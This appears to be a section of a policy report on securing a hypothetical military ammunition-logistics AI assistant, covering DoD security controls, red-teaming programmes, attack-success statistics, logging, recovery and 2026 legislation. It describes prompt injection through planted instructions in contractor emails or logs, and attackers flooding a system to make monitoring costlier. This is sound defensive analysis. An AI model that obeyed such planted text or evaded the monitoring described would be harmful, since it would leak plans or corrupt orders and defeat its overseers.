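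The availability rating depends on the staff's skills as much as on the computers. If the division stops practising manual resupply, an outage could leave the guns without shells, and the rating should rise to high.

The guide recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least every time its authorisation comes up for renewal, in case they have become more sensitive than the rating reflects. That could happen if the assistant began combining routine stock reports into a summary that revealed an offensive.

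### Matching threats to controls

A control is a standard protective measure from a government catalogue, such as least privilege. The guide lists threats and controls for each stage of a system's life, but readers must often work out which controls address which threats. For systems in use, it lists 23 threats, followed by one general paragraph of countermeasures and a long list of controls. One of the 23 threats is "injection attacks", but the guide never uses the term "prompt injection".

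The division's security team would therefore have to work out which controls deal with each threat and how to test those controls. The table lists controls and tests for five threats to the invented assistant.

| Threat | Controls in the guide | In the assistant | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection attacks | Information flow enforcement, input validation | Contractors' emails reach only the reader model | Send emails with planted instructions |
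| Broken access control | Access enforcement, least privilege | Clerks can't open fire plans | Log in as a clerk and ask for one |
| Tampering with the model | Provenance, integrity checks | The server loads only signed files | Change one number in a file and restart |
| Junk or false data | Input validation, system monitoring | Software compares deliveries with signed receipts | Enter a false delivery of 400 shells |
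| Denial of service | Contingency plan testing, system backup | Staff can resupply by hand | Switch the assistant off for a day |

### Exceptions and authorisation

The guide lets a system's owners change or leave out controls if they record this in the security plan. Any risk that remains goes on a list of problems to fix, with deadlines. For example, the division's engineers might still send bridge reports as free text because their fixed form isn't ready. The entry would name the missing control, the temporary protection (an officer reads each report and enters the road's condition), the person responsible and the date the form is due.

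If a scan finds a serious flaw, administrators fix it and developers then test the model again, because the fix may have changed how the model works. If nobody can fix the flaw in time, the official can refuse to authorise the system or explain in writing why the division should use it anyway. If there are gaps in the evidence for a system, the official can grant only a limited authorisation with conditions. For example, the ammunition assistant might start with two battalions for three months.

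Officials may accept the risk of not monitoring a system if they justify it in writing, but that would be a bad choice for an assistant that reads contractors' emails.

The authorisation covers the system that hosts the model. A separate assessment covers the model's source, training, scans and test results, and the evidence goes into the system's file. Adding a model to an approved system therefore doesn't usually require a new authorisation, although the authorising official can demand one and should if the risk has changed. This saves time, but a very different model could be added without a new authorisation if the official misjudges the change.

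The guide sets no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. It says authorising officials aren't responsible for how well a model performs, though they should consider it. A wrong stock figure does the same harm whether an intruder or the model caused it, so the division's senior logistics officer should separately approve the assistant's accuracy.

### The guide's limits and its successor

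Most of the guide is advice. Pentagon organisations must get their systems authorised, but they can choose which of the listed controls suit them. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in use. It recommends applying its advice to them during upgrades and annual reviews, so an older assistant could run for months without these checks. The guide does not cover performance standards or zero trust.

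In September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the framework on which the guide is based. It criticised the old framework for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new one has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into use.

The announcement contains no controls specific to AI, so it doesn't replace the guide's tables. The chief information officer's online library still listed the guide in July 2026, with no successor. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on newer guidance that took effect on 8 September, but that guidance covers the use of AI to write software. A team preparing an authorisation now would have to fit the guide's AI controls into the new phases itself.

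### Red teaming an assistant

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Before testing the ammunition assistant, the team and the division should agree on what counts as a successful attack, such as getting a fire plan out of the headquarters or a wrong quantity into a signed order, rather than just making the model write something rude.

The team should attack a copy of the whole system, filled with invented records. Some testers could start with only a contractor's email address, others with a clerk's account, and others with full technical documents. Comparing their results would show how much the assistant's safety depends on the enemy not knowing how it works. The testers should record failed attacks as well as successful ones, because the team needs both to calculate a success rate.

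The Pentagon has run public exercises of this kind through its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. The first, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. For a later one, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 clinicians and health analysts to test three language models. They tested the models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*.

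Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) reports that the participants found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases". That total mixes security flaws with other faults and doesn't show how often an attack would work. The choice of testers is still worth copying, because a clinician can spot a dangerous omission in a medical summary that a hacker would miss, and an experienced supply clerk could do the same for an ammunition order.

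DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is building a more permanent red team through a programme called SABER. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan of repeated exercises under realistic conditions. The plan starts with four months of planning, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Over the next nine months, the team attacks driverless ground vehicles in four exercises and uses the results to improve its methods. The team then does the same with drones and writes up the lessons. Testers get different amounts of information about their targets, to measure how much that information affects the results (DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025)).

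SABER doesn't test language models. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that industry was already working on those. His main criticism of earlier testing was that it concentrated on the model, when an adversary could also attack the sensors, data and communication links around it. That criticism still applies to the ammunition assistant.

No SABER results appear to be public. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so some findings may not be available until 2028. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

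### How to read a test result

If a red team tries 300 times to make the invented assistant leak a fire plan and never succeeds, the attack could still work. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, about 5% of such tests would end with no successes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

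A 1% attack success rate is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Attempts with no success | Highest likely success rate (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance with 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

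If each attempt takes a person ten minutes, 300 take 50 hours and 6,000 take 1,000 hours, so the larger tests need automated attackers.

The figures in the table also apply only if the attempts are independent. If the team ran 30 different attacks ten times each, and the repeats nearly always ended the same way, its 300 attempts would provide little more evidence than 30.

Even a good test can make the assistant look safer than it is, because real attackers learn from their failures. An average can also hide a serious weakness. If one type of document out of 100 always got past the defences and the others never did, a test that tried each type equally often would show an attack success rate of 1%, even though an attacker who found that type would succeed every time.

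This arithmetic applies to the model's behaviour, which varies from one attempt to the next. A software rule that blocks unapproved addresses should work every time, so testers should read its code and try every route out of the system.

Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil after "months of security testing". The length of a test is weak evidence of its quality. A buyer needs to know how many different attacks the testers tried, what they knew about the system, whether they could adapt their attacks, what counted as success and which version they tested. The buyer also needs to know who ran the test, since suppliers want good results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon lead its own tests and continue them after purchase.

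### Testing again after an update

When a supplier sends a new model, the division should repeat every test that depends on the model's behaviour. These include the tests using planted emails and old supply questions with known answers, and checks that the model still requests tools in the right format and doesn't refuse legitimate work. A change to the standing instructions, a filter or the retrieval software can also alter the model's answers, so it needs the same tests. Access rules enforced by unchanged software need only a quick check.

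The division should keep some of its test attacks secret from the supplier. If the supplier knew all of them, it could train the next model to resist those attacks without making it much safer against others.

Small differences between versions may be due to chance. For example, three of 300 attacks might work on the new model and none on the old one. If the two models were equally resistant, all three successes would still fall on the new model about one time in eight. The division should hold back the update anyway until it has dealt with the three attacks, since it now knows that they work.

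The Pentagon aims to have the latest models within 30 days of release, which leaves enough time for 300 attempts by hand. Making 6,000 attempts by hand would take about six people working full time for the whole month.

The supplier may also learn of a flaw before the division does, so the contract should require prompt notice. A Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

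### What to log, and who may read it

Monitoring makes repeated attempts risky for the attacker. In the example above, 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, gave a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. If every failed attempt also had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, and staff then shut the attacker out, that chance would fall to about 17%.

The DoD guide offers little help with the details. Its table for monitoring contains only five controls, none of which specifies what to log. For each request, the ammunition assistant should record:

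- the user, the time and the question
- the passages retrieved, and who sent them
- the versions of the model and its standing instructions
- every tool request, including those the software refused
- the draft, the officer's changes and the order sent

An investigator could use this record to trace an order for 68 shells back to a line in a contractor's email. If the record left out refused requests, the investigator might miss an attack that failed on Monday and succeeded on Tuesday.

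Anyone who stole the log would also learn what the staff were planning. Security staff could do most of their work with names, times and tool requests, and would need a second person's approval to open the questions and drafts. The system should record who reads the log, and the assistant should have no access to the log.

Commanders shouldn't use the log to judge their staff. Officers who think a superior reads every question may go back to public chatbots, where the division can't see an attack.

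### Signs of a compromise

Most warning signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps requesting tools it may not use | A planted instruction | A new version handles tools badly |
| One account searches every battalion's records | A stolen account | An officer is preparing an exercise |
| No record explains the quantity in a draft | A planted instruction | The model made a mistake |
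| Stock rises without a signed receipt | A false record | The paperwork is late |
| Someone opens a decoy fire plan | A thief is searching the files | A user is curious |

The decoy is a false plan that nobody needs for their work. The guide lists a similar control called tainting, which means planting data that helps reveal a theft.

False alarms will greatly outnumber real ones. If the assistant handles 500 requests a day and 1% of the harmless ones set off an alarm, staff will have about 150 false alarms a month. With one real attack a month, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Combining warning signs helps, because an unusual quantity is more suspicious if the model had just read an outside email and tried to call a forbidden tool.

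Attackers can also make monitoring harder. The guide warns that they may flood a system with junk data to influence its answers, or send queries that make it more expensive to monitor.

The Army wants AI agents to do some of this work. Its Project Griffin would use agents to read data from network sensors and automatically act against intruders, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). An Army official warned that vulnerable agents would make things worse: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". An agent that reads logs also reads anything an attacker has written in them, so it too could follow a planted instruction.

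### Isolating one component

The best public example of automatic isolation comes from the Army's 2026 tests, when monitoring tools cut off a suspicious application. The platform's applications come from over 60 vendors, Axios reported, so it is valuable to be able to remove one without shutting down the rest. Security teams also keep scanning software after it is added to the platform.

This shows that the Army can isolate an application quickly, but not how often its tools isolate a healthy one. Axios doesn't report what triggered the alarm, how long the application was offline or what soldiers used instead.

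If the ammunition assistant shut down at every alarm, it would shut down five times a day. An enemy could also set off an alarm just before an attack to leave the staff without the assistant. Automatic isolation therefore makes most sense when the alarm is rarely wrong and the division can manage without the component.

The reader model fits that description, because staff can read contractors' emails themselves for a few hours. Losing the main model would be more inconvenient, but officers could still look up stocks and calculate demand with ordinary software. If the stock database is suspect, so is every answer based on it, and the division should switch to manual work. An officer should make that decision under rules the division has agreed in advance.

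### Restoring trusted data

Restarting an isolated component isn't enough, because the false records or stolen keys that caused the problem may still be there. The division could recover in this order:

1. Cut the component's connections and cancel its keys, but leave it running long enough for investigators to copy its memory.
2. Warn users which answers may be wrong, and stop any trucks that left because of them.
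3. Use the log to find the earliest sign of the intruder.
4. Reinstall the software from signed files, and restore the data from a backup made before that time.
5. Enter the deliveries and firing since the backup from signed paper records, then compare the result with a physical count.
6. Repeat the attack that worked, along with the usual tests, before reconnecting the component.

Finding a backup made before the intrusion may be difficult. If the division kept nightly backups for only a week and the intruder had arrived ten days earlier, every copy might contain false records. Keeping weekly backups for several months would help, as long as the assistant's accounts couldn't change or delete them.

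If the physical count doesn't match the restored records, the staff have missed something, such as a false delivery receipt or an unrecorded transfer between battalions. They should keep working by hand until they find out what it was.

The authorising official should then decide whether the authorisation still holds. If the intruder got in through a weakness the official had accepted in writing, such as the free text in the engineers' bridge reports, the division should fix it before using the assistant again.

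## Rules, and the dispute over speed

Whoever authorises the ammunition assistant is under orders from the defence secretary to move quickly, while a law passed by Congress calls for stronger security. They can comply with both, but so far the Pentagon has acted much more visibly on the orders than on the law.

### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026) tells the armed forces to become "AI-first" and starts seven projects, each due to give a demonstration within six months. One is GenAI.mil, another develops agents for office work, and a third, Agent Network, develops agents for decisions ranging from campaign planning to striking targets.

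The memorandum gave every part of the Pentagon 30 days to send its data catalogue to the chief AI office, the CDAO. Within security guidelines, that office can order the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses its requests has seven days to justify it to the under secretary for research and engineering. This should help planners who can't get other units' truck and stock records. But a valid purpose is a looser test than least privilege. A planner with good reason to see one battalion's stocks could receive the whole division's unless somebody narrows the request.

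The strategy makes the 30-day target for new models a "primary procurement criterion". Contracts must allow "any lawful use", the demand at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

Hegseth's main argument is that military AI is a race, so "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Read literally, the quoted statement doesn't excuse weak access controls. However, Hegseth also tells officials to remove obstacles in areas including authorisations to operate, testing and certification, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

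A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. It could therefore set aside the Pentagon's July 2025 guide to AI security, but not a section of the defence act.

The strategy measures success by speed of deployment, number of users and effect on missions, but its unclassified text sets no measure of security. A manager whose funding depends on user numbers has a reason to add users before fixing permissions.

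Two other orders affect the ammunition assistant. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review, which could discourage the division from practising resupply by hand. A commander could argue that switching the assistant off halfway through an exercise counts as meaningful use, because it tests the assistant. The strategy also requires systems built from parts that can be swapped for other companies' versions, which would make it easier to replace a supplier that pulled out. Removing Claude took about seven months.

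### What Congress ordered

Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been part of the defence authorisation acts that Congress passes each year, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth's strategy.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI. The policy must cover model tampering, data leaks, supply-chain attacks and, by name, prompt injection, which the July 2025 guide never mentions. It must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A separate report to Congress must identify gaps in current security and assess the risks from AI software that staff use with or without permission.

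U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI, and then put the requirements into its contracts. The framework covers data poisoning, insider threats and theft, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefit of each requirement against how much it would slow development, so Congress considered the same trade-off as Hegseth.

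The act sets no deadline for the supplier framework. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites the slow precedent of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive data. CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 act and wasn't final until autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive around the end of 2031.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to cover AI in the cybersecurity training that all its military and civilian staff take.

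Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and from companies linked to its funder, High Flyer. The secretary can grant waivers case by case, such as for research or counterterrorism. Summaries of the section differ on other foreign models. The Congressional Research Service describes a ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whereas Kraus writes that the secretary only has to consider restricting other companies from such countries. Kraus's account is more detailed, but a buyer should check the statute before choosing or ruling out another Chinese company's model.

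Section 1533 of the U.S. *FY2026 NDAA* creates a team to develop a standard method for assessing AI models. Its purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement", so it isn't purely a safety measure. The act also sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud systems, but requires the secretary to certify the change to Congress before abolishing certain red teams.

### Which deadlines the Pentagon met

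No public document confirms that the Pentagon met any of the deadlines that had passed by 8 December 2026. The dates for section 1533 come from AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

| Requirement | Deadline | Public record on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy (1512) | 16 June 2026 | No published policy known |
| Report to Congress (1512) | 31 August 2026 | No published report known |
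| Update on supplier rules (1513) | 16 June 2026 | Unclear |
| New training (1515) | 18 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Model assessment team (1533) | June 2026 | Unclear |
| Model assessment framework (1533) | June 2027 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon may still have met the deadlines, because the law requires it to send the report to two congressional committees but not to publish it, and a policy can circulate internally. In early August, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the report as still owed. On 31 August, the day the report was due, the Pentagon's chief information officer signed the guidance on writing software with AI, but nothing public connects that guidance to section 1512. The division's security team should ask the chief information officer's staff whether a policy exists.

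### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next defence act was nearly complete but not yet law on 8 December, when the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the committee's June bill and the version the House passed in July. The House also released a text, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two texts still differed.

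A House subcommittee's May draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contained three proposals on military AI. Their wording may have changed since, or negotiators may have dropped them, so the details below are worth checking against the December text.

The first proposal would create one office to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The reports would include near misses, so an officer who caught an order for 68 shells instead of 680 would probably have to report it. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before allowing continued use of the system. It would also have to send Congress an unclassified annual report on trends, which would help fill a large gap in the evidence if it became public.

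The second would write into law the 30-day target for new models, along with security tests, supplier checks and a register of versions. It would apply only to platforms that many parts of the Pentagon share, such as GenAI.mil, and the only measurements it would require are of time.

The third would update the policy on autonomous weapons and extend the rules to AI that influences decisions about using force. It names operational planning, so it would cover a system like Thunderforge. Whether it would cover the ammunition assistant is debatable, because the assistant reads fire plans but doesn't recommend targets. Existing programmes could continue while the Pentagon wrote the new rules.

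Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is stricter. It would require an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve each "high-consequence" use in writing. The Pentagon would first need realistic tests, including attacks where feasible, and logs, monitoring and a fallback plan. It would have to notify Congress 15 days before first using a new category of such AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

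The bill's definition of high-consequence AI mentions "mission-critical logistics", but logistics is not among the categories that the secretary must designate. An ammunition assistant would therefore need this approval only if the secretary decided that its failure could cause deaths or a major mission failure. Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. There has been no public sign of progress since.

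The Senate Armed Services Committee's own bill contains some similar ideas. According to the committee's summary, it would put the review process for military AI into law, create a central record of incidents and require security standards for AI agents. It also asks for a study of whether AI is eroding essential military skills, which would directly affect whether staff could still resupply the guns by hand.

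The U.S. House of Representatives' 8 December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a pilot programme for tools that automatically check how well AI systems protect their data.

### Allied rules

NATO has principles for military AI rather than detailed security requirements. Its 2021 AI strategy calls for systems that are lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and under human control, and for efforts to reduce bias. An official could organize an assessment around these principles, but they set no deadlines and no maximum rate of successful attacks. The European Union's AI Act doesn't supply such requirements either, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

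In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five countries advised using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Their advice is the most practical allied document, but it is hard to reconcile with Agent Network, which is meant for planning and battle management. American agencies helped write the advice, so the disagreement is partly within the US government.

Michael Cody, a critic of corporate AI in the military, argued in Foreign Policy In Focus that America's intelligence partners have good reason to ask whether pooling data makes their secrets less safe. NATO's purchase of Maven suggests that this worry hasn't stopped allies from adopting American systems, though they may still doubt that the United States will keep their data safe.

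### The cost of waiting

Defence officials argue that AI must speed up American forces' decisions against opposing militaries, according to Vincent. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes of the CDAO said that moving his office under the department's technology chief had let it work much faster.

Speed has been useful in practice. Transportation Command needed its new apps as soon as the war with Iran began, and getting them months later would not have met that need. But nobody has published a comparison between a force that waited for testing and one that didn't, and the strategy's unclassified text gives no evidence of how fast rivals are moving.

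Security is one of the better arguments for updating models quickly. During 2026, newer versions of Claude became much harder to mislead with planted text when operating a computer. A division that kept an old model because it felt safer would also have kept that model's weaknesses, while attackers gained access to better models. Updating helps only if someone tests the new version, since an update can also introduce faults.

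Whether delay does more harm than haste depends on the task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant would prevent one ammunition shortage a month among the division's ten battalions, and that testing takes two months. Waiting would allow two shortages on average. If skipping the tests creates a 10% chance of an attack that leaves all ten battalions short, starting immediately would cause one shortage on average, so it is better. If the chance is 30%, it would cause three, and waiting is better.

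The break-even point is 20% on these figures, but it should be lower because a division can lend shells to one battalion but not to ten at once. A trial with two battalions has the same break-even point but avoids the worst case, in which ten battalions need shells at the same time.

Officials' case for the newest models would be weaker if staff planned just as well with a six-month-old model as with the latest one. That seems likely for the ammunition assistant, because its worst errors came from a missing fire plan and a false LOGSTAT, and a better model couldn't check the actual stock either.

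The Pentagon has also moved more slowly than its strategy requires. ChatGPT reportedly went through months of security testing before it joined GenAI.mil, though a supplier's first model may take longer to test than an update. In September, officials still described GenAI.mil's move to classified networks as a future step.

### Adding security later

Officials also argue that they can strengthen security as systems spread. The Army's experience with its battlefield platform partly supports this argument. According to its chief information officer, the Army fixed many of the prototype's security problems within days or weeks. If the Army had waited for a perfect design, it might have found them later.

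It is less clear whether the Army fixed the access controls and logging, which are harder to add once many applications share the same data. The platform has kept growing.

Adding security later also requires staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported a Government Accountability Office finding that the office overseeing responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the separate office that oversees operational testing, from 126 civilian posts to 30. Staffing there later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. These figures don't include the security staff who work on individual systems, but the testing office has shrunk and the AI office has stayed short-staffed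 while the Pentagon's use of AI has grown.

The Pentagon has put off security work before. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* reported in September 2026 on a warning from Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander. If decades of postponed upkeep left ordinary networks exposed, a promise to finish setting an assistant's permissions later needs a deadline and a named person responsible for meeting it.

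The officials' argument would be stronger if the Pentagon published the dates on which it found and fixed serious flaws, and most fixes came before the next large group of users was added. It would be weaker if the same flaws stayed open through several expansions. The Pentagon could leave out technical details that would help an attacker when publishing the dates.

### Pooled data and habit

Critics think the weaknesses are growing faster than the safeguards. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) also called for protections in the fiscal 2027 act. Cody argues that each new user adds an account, stored files and connections to defend, and that people become less careful with a tool they use every day.

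GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million users in about nine months. But the policy that Congress wanted by June has not appeared in public. The Cloud One breach shows that intruders can get into a large shared platform.

The Pentagon authorises its systems, limits what data they may hold and has a guide to AI security, though most of the guide is advice, so "without guardrails" is an overstatement. There is no public case of an enemy stealing data through GenAI.mil or any other military AI assistant. Some users have moved to GenAI.mil from less protected public chatbots.

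Cody's prediction about habits is difficult to disprove because he doesn't say when discipline will have eroded enough to cause a major breach. If no breach happens, he can say that it hasn't eroded enough yet. He also accuses military leaders of believing that training can solve the problem. Section 1515 does rely on training, but sections 1512 and 1513 also call for technical protections.

The Pentagon could test his claim by checking a random sample of uploads each month for material that doesn't belong on the platform. The results would support him if people made more mistakes after a year on the platform than in their first month, and count against him if the share of such uploads stayed level or fell as users gained experience. The auditors would need strict limits on what they could read, because their sample would be a valuable target.

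### What suppliers fear

AI companies may have to satisfy several sets of rules at once. As Courtney points out, programme managers have to meet both the 30-day target for new models and the duties in the defence act, and their contractors face the same competing demands.

The rules for suppliers are also changing. Under section 1513, the Pentagon must build its AI requirements on existing frameworks such as CMMC. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, which was due to start in November, and began a review to make compliance easier. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still working through contractors' comments in September. A supplier preparing for section 1513 therefore doesn't know what the new rules will build on.

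Reporting duties could also overlap. Another Senate bill, which Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed in October, would require AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days.

Suppose an intruder planted false records in an assistant that one of these companies hosted. The October bill and the House reporting programme could both require a report, and S. 4656 separately defines an incident to include tampering with retrieved documents. If all three passed unchanged, the company's lawyers might spend the first day working out which deadline applied.

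Lawyers at Wiley, a firm that advises government contractors, criticised the House programme's broad definitions and weak protection for companies that report problems (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*). They noted that the draft forbids punishing someone "on the basis of that report alone", which could leave room for punishment on related grounds. They warned that companies might become less willing to share unfinished models with the Pentagon.

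So far, most of these conflicts are hypothetical. As of early December, the reporting bills weren't law and section 1513 had produced no public requirements. Eight companies signed agreements in May to put their AI on classified networks, months after section 1513 passed, so the prospect of stricter rules hadn't driven them away. Anthropic, the best-known supplier to leave, left over a dispute about how the military could use its models.

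There is also good reason to require reports, because Transportation Command was unaware of most of the serious intrusions the Senate found at its contractors. Congress could keep the requirement and remove most of the confusion by setting one definition of an incident, one deadline and one office to receive reports. Companies that still withheld models after that would be objecting to disclosure itself rather than to conflicting rules.
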